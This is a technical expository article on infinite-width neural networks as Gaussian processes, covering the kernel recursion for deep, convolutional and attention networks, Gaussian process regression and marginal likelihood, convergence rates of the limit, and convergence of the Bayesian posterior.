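# Infinite-width neural networks as Gaussian processes: what the limit predicts about the posterior, and what exact inference costs

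## Bayesian neural networks, Gaussian processes and conditioning on data

A neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) is the random function that a neural network with random weights becomes as its hidden layers grow infinitely wide. Statisticians have long used Gaussian processes to fit curves and surfaces to noisy data, and a single function of two inputs, the kernel, is enough to specify an NNGP. Bayesian inference, which updates a probability distribution in light of data, has no exact solution for an ordinary network but reduces to linear algebra for a Gaussian process. Approximating a wide finite network with an infinite one therefore gives predictions with error bars from a formula. The formula requires a lot of computation when there are many data points, and a finite network does not behave exactly like its infinite counterpart.

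### The network and its prior

A fully connected network passes its input through a series of layers, each a row of units. A unit multiplies every number coming from the layer before it by a weight, adds the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function φ to the sum. Common choices of φ are tanh, which is S-shaped, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Their number, L, is the depth of the network, and the number of units in each, N, is its width. With one hidden layer and one output, the whole network is

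f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ φ(aⱼ + uⱼ·x),  j = 1, …, N

where uⱼ holds the weights from the input to unit j, aⱼ is that unit's bias, vⱼ is its weight in the output, and b is the output bias. A deeper network repeats the step, with the values φ(…) of one layer serving as inputs to the next.

In a Bayesian neural network, the weights and biases have a prior distribution, which describes them before any data arrive. The usual prior makes them independent and normal with mean zero. The biases have variance σ_b² at every width, while the weights leaving a hidden layer of N units have variance σ_w²/N. *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves, 2026) explains the division by N. The output f(x) is a sum over the N hidden units, and each adds variance, so with weights of constant variance a network of width 10,000 would have about a hundred times the output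 variance of one of width 100. Dividing by N keeps the variance of f(x) at σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ²] at every width, where E[φ²] is the average squared output of a hidden unit.

### Likelihood, posterior and marginal likelihood

Suppose that n training examples are available, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ, and that every target equals the network's output plus independent normal noise of variance s². The likelihood p(y | w) is then the probability density of the observed targets when the weights are w. It falls as the squared errors of the network grow, and it falls faster when s² is small. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior p(w):

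p(w | y) = p(y | w) p(w) / p(y)

The left-hand side is the weight-space posterior, the distribution of the weights after conditioning on data. The denominator p(y) is the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the likelihood averaged over weights drawn from the prior. A Bayesian predicts at a new input by averaging the outputs of all possible networks, weighted by their posterior probability. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Fortuin, 2021) contrasts this with standard maximum-likelihood training, which keeps only one setting of the weights.

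These averages are very hard to compute. A network that takes an image of 784 pixels and has two hidden layers of 1,000 units contains just under 1.8 million weights and biases, so both the marginal likelihood and the prediction are integrals over 1.8 million dimensions. Because the output depends on the hidden weights through φ, these integrals have no closed form in general. Practitioners instead use approximations or Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability.

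### Weights and functions

Every setting of the weights determines a function from inputs to outputs, so a distribution over weights induces a distribution over functions. Swapping two hidden units along with all their weights gives a new point in weight space but the same function, and a layer of N units can be arranged in N! ways. The posterior over weights can therefore have many equivalent peaks even when the function-space posterior, the distribution of the network's outputs after conditioning on data, is simple.

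A straight line shows, more simply than a network, how a prior over weights becomes a prior over functions. In the *Regression* chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) use the model f(x) = w₁ + w₂x, with independent standard normal priors on the intercept and the slope. The values f(x) and f(x′) are then jointly normal with mean zero and covariance 1 + xx′. Because the line's values at any finite set of points are also jointly normal, this covariance is enough to make the same predictions without the weights.

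Williams (1997), in *Computing with infinite networks*, rewrote the predictive integral over weights as an integral over function values. The weights affect the prediction only through the network's outputs at the n training inputs and the test input, so a weight prior matters only through the joint distribution it gives to those n + 1 outputs. For a finite network that distribution is complicated, and it is hard to see what a given prior implies about it. *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (2025) gives this difficulty as the reason most users choose independent normal weights with an adjustable variance. Fortuin warns that in a space of very many dimensions, a standard normal prior puts nearly all its mass on a thin spherical shell, which seldom reflects what the user believes.

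### Gaussian processes and kernels

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. It is specified by a mean function, usually set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. The random line above is a Gaussian process with kernel 1 + xx′. The squared exponential kernel, exp(−½|x − x′|²), is a more flexible standard example. Its random functions are smooth curves, and their values have a correlation of 0.88 at inputs half a unit apart and 0.01 at inputs three units apart.

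For n training inputs, the kernel gives an n-by-n kernel matrix K with k(xᵢ, xⱼ) in row i and column j. A function can be a kernel only if this matrix is a valid covariance matrix for every choice of inputs, meaning that it never implies a negative variance. The definition of a Gaussian process also ensures that adding inputs does not change the joint distribution of the values at the existing ones. The method relies on this consistency property, which makes a computation with n training points and one test point exact even though the process has a value at infinitely many other inputs.

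### The regression formulas

Let k∗ be the column of n kernel values between a test input x∗ and the training inputs. Before any data arrive, the n noisy targets and the unknown value f(x∗) are jointly normal. The targets have covariance matrix K + s²I, where I is the identity matrix, because independent noise adds s² to the variance of each target and nothing to the covariances between them. The covariances of the targets with f(x∗) are the entries of k∗, and f(x∗) itself has variance k(x∗, x∗). Conditioning a joint normal distribution on some of its components leaves a normal distribution for the others, and here the result is

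mean of f(x∗) = k∗ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

variance of f(x∗) = k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k∗

In the posterior mean, the product (K + s²I)⁻¹y contains one coefficient for each of the n training points. The prediction at x∗ is the sum of these coefficients, each multiplied by the corresponding kernel value in k∗. For a given coefficient, a training point therefore contributes more when its function value covaries more strongly with the one at x∗.

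With a squared exponential kernel, noise variance s² = 0.25, and a single observation y = 2 at a distance of about 0.67 from the test input, k∗ is 0.8. The predicted mean is 0.8 × 2 / 1.25 = 1.28, and the variance falls from its prior value of 1 to 1 − 0.64/1.25 = 0.49. A second observation of 2 at the same place raises the mean only to 1.42 and lowers the variance only to 0.43, because the matrix being inverted includes the covariance between the two training points, and inverting it discounts what they have in common. As s² goes to zero, the mean function passes through every data point, and as s² grows, it flattens towards zero.

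The posterior variance at x∗ is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the observations. As Rasmussen and Williams point out, it depends on the training inputs but not the targets, so even very surprising targets don't change the error bars unless the user re-estimates the noise or the kernel. Both formulas describe the underlying function, and the variance of a new noisy measurement at x∗ is larger by s².

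The posterior mean can also be obtained without probability, through kernel ridge regression, which finds the function that minimises the average squared error on the training data plus λ times the function's squared norm. The norm is defined by the kernel and is large for functions that are rough by the kernel's standard. When λ = s²/n, the solution is identical to the Gaussian process mean. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, trace this result to Kimeldorf and Wahba (1970). Someone who needs only point predictions from an infinitely wide Bayesian network could therefore use kernel ridge regression and get the same values. Kanagawa and colleagues also show that the posterior variance plus s² equals the squared worst-case error of ridge regression over functions of unit norm, when the noise is included in the kernel.

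### The marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process

Under the model the targets are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance K + s²I, so the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is simply the log density of that distribution:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + s²I) − (n/2) log 2π

The quadratic term measures fit. It is close to zero when the kernel makes targets of that size and pattern probable, and strongly negative otherwise. The log-determinant measures how widely the prior spreads its probability over possible data sets, and it lowers the score of a kernel flexible enough to fit almost any of them. The last term depends only on n.

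A single observation, y = 2, illustrates the trade-off. Let c be the prior variance of the target, including noise. At c = 1.25 the log marginal likelihood is −2.63, because the observation is large relative to the prior's spread. It reaches its maximum, −2.11, at c = 4. At c = 100 the fit is nearly perfect, but the log marginal likelihood falls to −3.24 because the prior spreads its probability over values far from 2. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, describes this balance as an automatic Occam's razor.

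Users choose hyperparameters, the settings of the kernel and the noise, by comparing marginal likelihoods. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a process with length scale 1 (the distance over which the function changes appreciably) and noise standard deviation 0.1. They compared that setting with a length scale of 0.3 and almost no noise, and with a length scale of 3 and noise of 0.89. The marginal likelihood was clearly highest for the setting that had produced the data. For a network kernel, the hyperparameters would be σ_w², σ_b², the depth and the choice of φ. However, the method compares only the models the user considers, and Fortuin cautions that when the prior is badly wrong, the marginal likelihood can lead the user to choose an inferior model.

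All three formulas require work with an n-by-n matrix, and exact computation takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n².

### How the correspondence came about

In work from the 1990s that became the 1996 book *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Radford Neal showed that the prior of a network with one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows. This happens because the output is a sum of many independent contributions, so the central limit theorem applies. Neal pursued this partly because he disagreed with keeping networks small to avoid overfitting. He argued that a Bayesian should choose a model that reflects beliefs about the problem, and that there is little reason to believe a few hidden units are enough for real problems.

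Neal showed that the limit exists, but his argument did not give the kernel needed to compute with it. Williams derived two kernels in closed form, one for hidden units that apply the error function, an S-shaped curve very close to tanh, and one for units with a bell-shaped response. The error-function kernel behaves very differently from the squared exponential. For inputs far from the origin, it is approximately 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two inputs. Two such inputs in the same direction therefore stay strongly correlated however far apart they are, and inputs on opposite sides of the origin are anti-correlated. Williams observed that, with these kernels, an infinite network may be easier to compute with than a finite one.

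Extending the result to deep networks took another two decades. In the meantime, other researchers had written down kernels that imitate several layers. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, credit Cho and Saul (2009) with the correct layer-by-layer recursion but consider their argument for it erroneous. Two groups then presented the correspondence between deep networks and Gaussian processes at the same 2018 conference. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, let the layers become infinitely wide one after another and used the resulting kernels for exact Bayesian prediction on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. Matthews and colleagues proved convergence when all the layers grow together, which is closer to how people widen networks in practice.

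Researchers have since extended the result to convolutional and attention networks. For a single hidden layer, Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves proved a theorem that does not require normal weights. It instead assumes that the parameters are independent with zero mean and finite variance, and that the hidden units' outputs also have finite variance. Much of the recent theory concerns where the limit stops applying. In *Lecture notes*, Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) treat the NNGP as the form of the Bayesian posterior for large width and few training examples. They stress that it lacks feature learning, meaning that the training targets do not change the representations in its hidden layers.

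## How the prior of a wide network becomes a Gaussian process

### One hidden layer

Neal's limit for a network with one hidden layer takes only a few lines to derive. Let zⱼ(x) = aⱼ + uⱼ·x be the pre-activation of hidden unit j, meaning the sum that the unit computes before it applies φ. Let each input weight have variance σ_w²/d, where d is the number of entries in x, and write each output weight as vⱼ = σ_w εⱼ/√N, where εⱼ is a standard normal variable. The network then becomes

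f(x) = b + (1/√N) Σⱼ σ_w εⱼ φ(zⱼ(x)),  j = 1, …, N

Take any finite set of inputs x₁, …, xₘ. Hidden unit j contributes a vector of m numbers to the outputs, σ_w εⱼ φ(zⱼ(x₁)), …, σ_w εⱼ φ(zⱼ(xₘ)). Every unit draws its own weights from the same distributions, so the N vectors are independent and identically distributed. Their mean is zero because εⱼ has mean zero and is independent of zⱼ, and the covariance between the entries for x and x′ is σ_w² E[φ(z(x)) φ(z(x′))]. By the multivariate central limit theorem, the sum of N such vectors divided by √N approaches a normal vector with that same covariance, provided the covariance is finite. The bias b is normal and takes the same value at every input, so it adds σ_b² to every covariance. The outputs at the m inputs therefore approach a joint normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

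K(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z(x)) φ(z(x′))]

As Matthews and colleagues note, these normal distributions are consistent with one another, so by the Kolmogorov extension theorem they define a single Gaussian process. The expectation is generally non-zero for two different inputs because each hidden unit applies the same weights to both. If the weights were not shared, an observation at x would provide information about f(x′) only through the bias.

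The formula for K does not contain the width N. Antognini (2019) points out in *Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes* that the formula is exact for one hidden layer of any width, and that only the shape of the distribution depends on N. With a single ReLU unit, normal weights and no biases, the output is exactly zero half the time, so it is not normally distributed, but its covariances already match the limit. One measure of shape is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a zero-mean variable divided by its squared variance. It is 3 for a normal variable and 3 + 15/N for the output of such a layer with N units, which gives 18 with one unit and about 3.12 with 128.

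A network with several outputs has a separate set of output weights for each. Two outputs are uncorrelated at every width, but at finite width they are dependent because they use the same hidden units. In the limit they become jointly normal, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. An infinitely wide network with ten outputs is therefore ten independent Gaussian processes with the same kernel.

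### Deeper networks and the kernel recursion

With two hidden layers, the output is again a sum of N terms, but the terms are no longer independent. Every second-layer unit takes its input from the same first layer, so unusually large values there affect all N terms, and the central limit theorem for independent terms does not apply directly.

Conditioning on the layer below gets around this. Hold the first layer's values fixed. With normal weights, the pre-activations of the second-layer units are then independent of one another and exactly normal, with covariance

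σ_b² + (σ_w²/N) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ(x)) φ(zⱼ(x′))

The average over j is random because it depends on the first layer's weights, and every second-layer unit shares it. As N grows, the average converges to a constant, its expected value, by the law of large numbers, and the dependence between the units disappears. The same argument extends the result to each later layer. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026) build their proof this way in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, bounding the error in the averages at each step of the computation.

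Lee and colleagues avoided the difficulty by widening the layers in turn. Matthews and colleagues widened them together and used a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables, whose joint distribution doesn't change when they are reordered. The hidden units in a layer are exchangeable even though they are dependent. The result holds even when the layers grow at very different rates, for example with n units in the first layer and n² in the second. It requires φ to be continuous and to satisfy |φ(u)| ≤ c + a|u| for some constants c and a, as ReLU, tanh and nearly all common choices do. Without some such condition the limit can fail. For example, Matthews and colleagues describe a function that turns a normal variable into a Cauchy variable, which has no mean, so the expectation in the kernel does not exist.

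Either route leads to the same recursion. The kernel of the first layer's pre-activations is

K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x′)/d

and each hidden layer updates it by

Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)]

where u and v are jointly normal with mean zero, variances Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) and Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′), and covariance Kˡ⁻¹(x, x′). After L hidden layers, Kᴸ is the NNGP kernel. For a given pair of inputs, each update needs only three numbers from the layer before, whatever the size of the inputs.

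### Closed forms for ReLU and the error function

The expectation in the recursion is a two-dimensional integral, and for some choices of φ it has a simple formula. For ReLU, let s and s′ be the variances of u and v, ρ their correlation, and θ = arccos ρ. Then

E[φ(u) φ(v)] = (√(s s′) / 2π) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

This is the arc-cosine kernel of Cho and Saul. For the error function, with c the covariance of u and v, the formula is the arcsine kernel that Williams derived:

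E[φ(u) φ(v)] = (2/π) arcsin( 2c / √((1 + 2s)(1 + 2s′)) )

The integral for tanh has no simple closed form, so Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves approximate tanh(x) by erf(√π x/2), which changes each 2 inside the arcsine to π/2. They also give formulas for the sigmoid, again using the error function, and an exact formula for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. If a network is made of several blocks, each with its own φ and independent output weights, its kernel is a weighted sum of the blocks' kernels.

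For any other φ, the integral requires numerical methods. Lee and colleagues tabulate it once on a grid of variances and correlations, then interpolate for every pair of inputs and every layer. They first rescale all inputs to the same length, so at each layer all inputs have the same variance.

A small example shows the recursion at work. Take ReLU, weight variance σ_w² = 2 and no biases, and two inputs at an angle of 60 degrees, each scaled so that x·x/d = 1. Then x·x′/d = 0.5, so the first layer's pre-activations have variance 2 and covariance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The angle θ is π/3, and the arc-cosine formula gives

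E[φ(u) φ(v)] = (2/2π) [0.866 + (2π/3)(0.5)] = 0.609

Multiplying by σ_w² gives a covariance of 1.218 after one hidden layer. For the variance, θ is zero, the expectation is 1, and the result is 2 again. Repeating the calculation gives these values:

| Hidden layers | Variance | Covariance | Correlation | Angle θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 60.0° |
| 1 | 2 | 1.218 | 0.609 | 52.5° |
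| 2 | 2 | 1.368 | 0.684 | 46.9° |
| 3 | 2 | 1.476 | 0.738 | 42.4° |
| 5 | 2 | 1.621 | 0.810 | 35.9° |
| 10 | 2 | 1.795 | 0.898 | 26.1° |

The correlation rises with every layer. Even two inputs that point in exactly opposite directions, with correlation −1, reach correlation 0 after one hidden layer and 0.32 after two. The rise slows with depth because a small angle θ between inputs shrinks by only about θ²/(3π) per layer. After a hundred layers, the two inputs in the example are still about 5 degrees apart.

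Without biases, the weight variance σ_w² does not affect this drift, because it multiplies the variances and the covariance alike and so cancels from the correlation. It does affect the variance, which each ReLU layer multiplies by σ_w²/2. Setting σ_w² = 2 therefore keeps the variance constant, while σ_w² = 1 would halve it at every layer. Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020), in *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes*, say that infinite depth leads to a complete loss of discriminative power. When all correlations are close to 1, a function drawn from the prior has almost the same value at every input of a given length, which makes such inputs hard to tell apart.

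With the error function, the same variances and the same two inputs, the correlation instead falls from 0.5 to 0.444 after one hidden layer and to 0.407 after two, and it continues towards zero. For S-shaped functions like this one, the direction of the drift depends on the weight and bias variances. A boundary separates the variances that give what physicists call the ordered phase, where correlations go to 1, from those that give the chaotic phase, where even inputs that start out very similar become distinct. Agrawal and colleagues summarise earlier work that found deep networks easiest to train near this boundary.

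### Which weights give a Gaussian limit

Normal weights make the derivation easier, but the theorem of Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves for one hidden layer does not require them. Proofs for deep networks with non-normal weights assume more than finite variance. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, allows any φ with bounded slope but assumes that the weights have 5·2ᴸ⁺¹ finite moments when comparing outputs at a single input, which is 20 for one hidden layer and 80 for three. Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, need only three finite moments. However, when the network has normal biases, they require φ to be bounded with three bounded derivatives, which allows tanh but not ReLU. Their proof replaces the weights one layer at a time with normal weights of the same mean and variance, and bounds the error from each replacement.

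The distributions of the biases and input weights cannot be chosen as freely as those of the later weights. Each pre-activation contains only one bias, whose variance does not shrink as the network widens, so a non-normal output bias makes the output non-normal at any width. Each pre-activation in the first layer sums the input weights times the d entries of x, and d does not grow with the width. If the input weights are non-normal, a network with one hidden layer still converges to a Gaussian process, but its hidden pre-activations at two inputs are not jointly normal, and the closed-form kernels above no longer apply. Giovagnini and colleagues therefore assume normal biases and input weights, and allow other distributions only for the later weights.

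The Gaussian limit requires the output weights to have finite variance. If their distribution has tails so heavy that the variance is infinite, as the Cauchy distribution does, the largest term in a sum of many weights remains a sizeable share of the total however many terms there are, and the sum does not become normal. Loría and Bhadra (2023), in *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks*, trace the theory of infinite-variance weights from a conjecture by Neal to a proof by Der and Lee (2005). When the weights follow a symmetric stable distribution with index α below 2, and the scaling is N^(−1/α) instead of N^(−1/2), the network converges to an α-stable process. Peluchetti and colleagues extended the result to deep networks in 2020.

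Neal simulated networks with heavy-tailed weights and saw functions with large jumps, which a Gaussian process with one of the usual network kernels does not produce. He also noted that a few hidden units can dominate the output of such a network, whereas each unit's contribution becomes negligible in the Gaussian limit. With heavy-tailed weights, the limiting process may have no covariance function, so the regression formulas do not apply. Loría and Bhadra recover part of them for networks whose hidden units output only the sign of their pre-activation. They write the limit, a stable process, as a Gaussian process with a random kernel and sample that kernel by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The training targets can then change the kernel's distribution, which they cannot do when the kernel is fixed. In one- and two-dimensional tests on functions with jumps, their method predicted better than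 both Gaussian processes and finite Bayesian networks. The computation it needs grows as a power of n that rises with the number of input dimensions, so it suits problems with two or three dimensions.

The derivation also assumes that the weights are independent. Orthogonal initialisation makes them dependent by drawing weight matrices with mutually perpendicular rows or columns, and Antognini lists it as an important exception. A prior on σ_w² also makes the weights dependent, since they all share one random scale. The limit is a Gaussian process given σ_w², so overall it is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different kernels.

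Dividing the sum by N instead of √N would send the variance of the output to zero as N grows. Theorists use the 1/N scaling to derive the mean-field limit, which describes how the distribution of hidden units changes during training (Huang and Deng, 2026, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*).

### A narrow layer among wide ones

The Gaussian process limit requires every hidden layer to widen. Some architectures rule this out, such as autoencoders, which compress their input by passing it through a small layer. Agrawal and colleagues proved that when some layers keep a fixed width while the others grow, the wide layers before such a bottleneck converge to a Gaussian process, and so do the wide layers after it. The whole network therefore becomes one Gaussian process applied to the output of another. Statisticians had already studied such compositions under the name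 deep Gaussian processes. The proof has to show that the limit of the composed networks equals the composition of their limits, which holds if the network after the bottleneck converges uniformly over its possible inputs.

A deep Gaussian process is not a Gaussian process. Its output is normal given the values in the bottleneck, but the variance depends on those values and is therefore random. Consider a network without biases that has a ReLU bottleneck of B units and is infinitely wide in every other hidden layer. Two outputs at the same input are uncorrelated, but they share the random variance, so when one is unusually large in magnitude, the other tends to be too. The correlation between their squares is 5/(2B + 15), which is 0.29 for one unit, 0.14 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. As the bottleneck widens, the dependence fades and the prior approaches the ordinary Gaussian process limit.

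For a network with biases, Agrawal and colleagues found that this dependence persists through infinitely many wide layers after the bottleneck for some weight variances and vanishes for others. Where it persists, a very deep ReLU network can still distinguish between inputs, which it cannot do without a bottleneck. On three example datasets, narrowing one hidden layer also raised the marginal likelihood.

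### Convolution, recurrence and attention

In a convolutional network, the units of a layer form channels. Each channel applies one small filter at every position of an image, and the filter combines all the channels of the layer below. A pre-activation is therefore a sum over channels as well as over the positions that the filter covers. The weights for different channels are independent, so the number of channels plays the part of N, while the image and the filter keep their size. The recursion has the same form as before but also follows positions. The covariance between position p of image x and position p′ of image x′ is

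Kˡ(x, p; x′, p′) = σ_b² + σ_w² × (average over filter offsets δ of E[φ(u) φ(v)])

where u and v are the pre-activations in the layer below at position p + δ of x and position p′ + δ of x′. Agrawal and colleagues credit this limit to Garriga-Alonso and colleagues and to Novak and colleagues, who both published in 2019.

In this formula, if the output layer has a separate weight for every position, only covariances with p = p′ contribute to the output, and each of these depends only on matching positions in the layer below. A network with different filters at different positions would therefore have exactly the same kernel. In the limit, sharing a filter across positions, which is the point of a convolution, makes no difference unless the network also averages over positions before the output.

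A recurrent network processes a sequence by applying the same weight matrices at every time step. Here the width is the size of the hidden state, and the number of steps is fixed. Agazzi and colleagues treat the network as a tensor program, a list of matrix multiplications and functions applied entry by entry, which can describe many architectures. Two pre-activations have covariance zero if they come from different weight matrices, but if they come from the same matrix, their covariance is the average product of corresponding entries in the two vectors that the matrix multiplied. Reusing a matrix changes the kernel, but the limit is still Gaussian.

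Attention, the main component of transformers, needs more care. It multiplies each element of a sequence, or token, by three random matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the inner product of one token's query with the other's key, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output for a token is the weighted average of all the values. Let D be the number of entries in a query. If the network divides the inner products by D, the scores converge to constants as D grows. The output is then a fixed combination of normal variables, so a single attention head has a Gaussian limit. But if the query and key matrices are independent, the constants are zero, so the softmax gives every token the same weight and the layer only averages the values.

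Transformers normally divide attention scores by √D. By the central limit theorem, the scores then approach normal variables instead of constants, and the output of one head is a mixture of normal distributions with random attention weights. To obtain a Gaussian process, the number of heads must also grow. Each head has its own matrices, so the central limit theorem applies to a sum over H heads divided by √H, as it does to a sum over hidden units. Agazzi and colleagues cite 2020 work by Hron and colleagues for the kernels under both scalings, while their own error bound covers a single head with division by D.

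### How fast the prior approaches the limit

To state how fast the network's prior distribution over outputs approaches the Gaussian one, we need a measure of the distance between them. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The convex distance is the same quantity restricted to events in which the outputs fall in a convex set, and the Kolmogorov distance restricts it to events in which a single output falls below some threshold. The p-Wasserstein distance is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the gap between paired draws from the two distributions, with the pairing chosen to make that average as small as possible. Larger values of p give more weight to large gaps, so a bound for p = 2 is stronger than the same bound for p = 1.

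Antognini measured how quickly the output of a network with one hidden layer approaches a normal distribution as the width N grows, for a single input. At each width tested between 8 and 148, the experiment sampled 10 million random ReLU networks with uniformly distributed weights and compared the cumulative distribution of their outputs with a normal one. The difference shrank as N^(−1.07), close to the predicted 1/N. The prediction comes from a series of corrections to the normal distribution. The first correction is of order 1/√N and proportional to the skewness of each hidden unit's contribution to the output, so it vanishes when the weights are symmetrically distributed and leaves a correction of order 1/N. General theorems about non-normal weights give only a 1/√N rate because they allow skewed weights.

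For normal weights, theorists have proved the faster rate. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, cite a proof by Trevisan (2023) that the p-Wasserstein distance shrinks as 1/N at any depth, provided that the kernel matrix of the chosen inputs is invertible. They also cite a lower bound of the same order for a single input, so no general theorem could improve on 1/N. When the kernel matrix is singular, the best known rate is 1/√N. The 2026 results for other settings are as follows:

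| Source | Setting | Distance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celli | Non-normal weights, any fixed depth, one input | Kolmogorov and 1-Wasserstein | N^(−1/2) |
| Celli | The same, several inputs | Convex | N^(−1/2) |
| Giovagnini and colleagues | Non-normal weights, normal biases, smooth φ, one input | Total variation and 1-Wasserstein | N^(−1/2) |
| Agazzi and colleagues | Normal weights; feedforward, recurrent and single-head attention networks | p-Wasserstein | N^(−1/2) |
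| Wiederhold and colleagues | Normal weights, one hidden layer, polynomial φ, all inputs in a bounded region | 2-Wasserstein, using the largest gap over the region | N^(−1/2) |

Giovagnini and colleagues also bound the 2-Wasserstein distance for non-normal weights, but this bound is much weaker. They state a rate of about N^(−1/4) in the introduction, while their theorem gives N^(−1/8) for networks with two or more hidden layers of equal width.

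All these rates omit constants, which can be large, partly because of depth. Matthews and colleagues drew 2,000 random ReLU networks at a time, evaluated them at ten inputs, and compared the results with draws from the Gaussian process. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' averages over a class of smooth functions. The discrepancy fell with width at every depth, but at a given width it was larger for deeper networks. Celli's bounds allow the depth L to grow with the width N, but only about as fast as the cube root of log N. That is roughly two layers at a width of one million, so the formula is of little use as a guide to real networks. Normal weights allow the depth to grow much faster. For ReLU with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, Celli's bound at a single input is of order √(L/N), so the depth only has to grow more slowly than the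 width.

The other reason is the number of inputs, which matters for regression because the relevant inputs include all n training points. Wiederhold and colleagues examined an earlier 2-Wasserstein bound of order 1/√N and found that its constant can grow with the number of inputs. Under a condition on the kernel matrix, the bound becomes a constant times √(n/N), which is not very informative unless the width N exceeds n. Part of this growth occurs because the distance adds up the errors at all n inputs. The error per input is again of order 1/√N.

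That observation let Wiederhold and colleagues compare the network and the Gaussian process as whole functions. Bounds at finitely many inputs do not limit the largest gap over a region, since two functions can agree at every chosen point and differ in between. They placed a grid on the region and refined it repeatedly, which works only because the error per input does not grow with the number of grid points. The last row of the table gives the resulting bound. Earlier bounds for whole functions either applied only to inputs on a sphere or had slower rates, such as N^(−1/8) for smooth φ on a ball.

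The restriction to polynomial φ is serious. A polynomial of degree r in d variables has a limited number of coefficients (66 for degree 2 and ten variables), and the rank of the kernel matrix can't exceed that number, however many inputs there are. The condition on the kernel matrix depends on this bound, and it fails for any kernel whose matrix has full rank at every set of distinct inputs. Wiederhold and colleagues sketch an extension to such kernels, but they expect a rate slower than N^(−1/2) that gets worse as the input dimension grows.

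## What the limit predicts about the posterior over functions

*Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the prior over functions converges as width grows, the posterior does too, under mild conditions on the likelihood. This needed a proof because Bayes' rule discards almost all of the prior and rescales the small part that fits the targets, so a difference between two priors that is negligible overall could matter a great deal in that part. Neal and later Matthews and colleagues had already compared wide Bayesian networks with the corresponding Gaussian processes on small problems and found good agreement. Matthews and colleagues also recommended that experiments on Bayesian networks routinely include the comparison.

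### The theorem and its conditions

Write f_N for the random function that a network of width N computes when its weights come from the prior, and f_N(X) for its outputs at the n training inputs. Suppose that f_N converges in distribution to some random function f as N grows. The theorem then makes the following assumptions:

- The targets depend on the weights only through the outputs f_N(X).
- The function ℓ that turns these outputs into a likelihood is the same at every width.
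- ℓ is continuous and bounded.
- The average of ℓ(f(X)) over the limit prior, which is the marginal likelihood, is greater than zero.

Under these conditions, the exact posterior over functions converges in distribution to the limit prior reweighted by the likelihood. If h(f) is some quantity computed from the function, its average under this reweighted distribution is

E[h(f) | y] = E[h(f) ℓ(f(X))] / E[ℓ(f(X))]

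where both averages on the right are over the limit prior.

Gaussian noise of fixed variance meets the conditions, because the likelihood is a smooth function that peaks where the outputs equal the targets. Classification with a softmax also meets them, because each example contributes a probability between 0 and 1. Noise-free observations violate them, because the likelihood is zero unless the function passes exactly through the data. A model with a second output that sets the logarithm of its own noise variance also violates them. If the first output matches a target exactly, the density of that target grows without bound as the variance shrinks. Imposing a minimum variance fixes this.

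The theorem does not require the limit f to be Gaussian, so it also covers the stable processes that arise from heavy-tailed weights. It concerns the exact Bayesian posterior, whereas approximate inference and gradient descent can lead to other distributions.

### Why the posterior converges

Convergence in distribution, or weak convergence, means that the average of h(f_N) tends to the average of h(f) for every h that is continuous and bounded. The proof applies this definition twice. At finite width, the posterior average of h is

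E[h(f_N) ℓ(f_N(X))] / E[ℓ(f_N(X))]

because the likelihood depends on the weights only through the outputs. In the denominator, ℓ is continuous and bounded, so its average converges to E[ℓ(f(X))]. In the numerator, the product of h and ℓ is also continuous and bounded, so its average converges to E[h(f) ℓ(f(X))]. The limit of the denominator is positive, so the ratio converges as well. Since this holds for every continuous and bounded h, the posterior converges weakly.

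If ℓ were unbounded, a few improbable functions with very large likelihoods could dominate the average at every finite width and yet be absent from the limit. The argument also requires a fixed dataset, because if n grew with N, the number of outputs ℓ depends on would grow too, and there would be no single ℓ whose average could converge.

This argument does not cover the mean of f(x∗), because h(f) = f(x∗) is unbounded. A variable that equals N with probability 1/N and is otherwise zero converges to zero in distribution, but its mean is 1 for every N. For unbounded quantities, Hron and colleagues therefore also require the average of |h| under the prior to converge to its average under the limiting prior, which must be finite. The posterior average of h then converges too.

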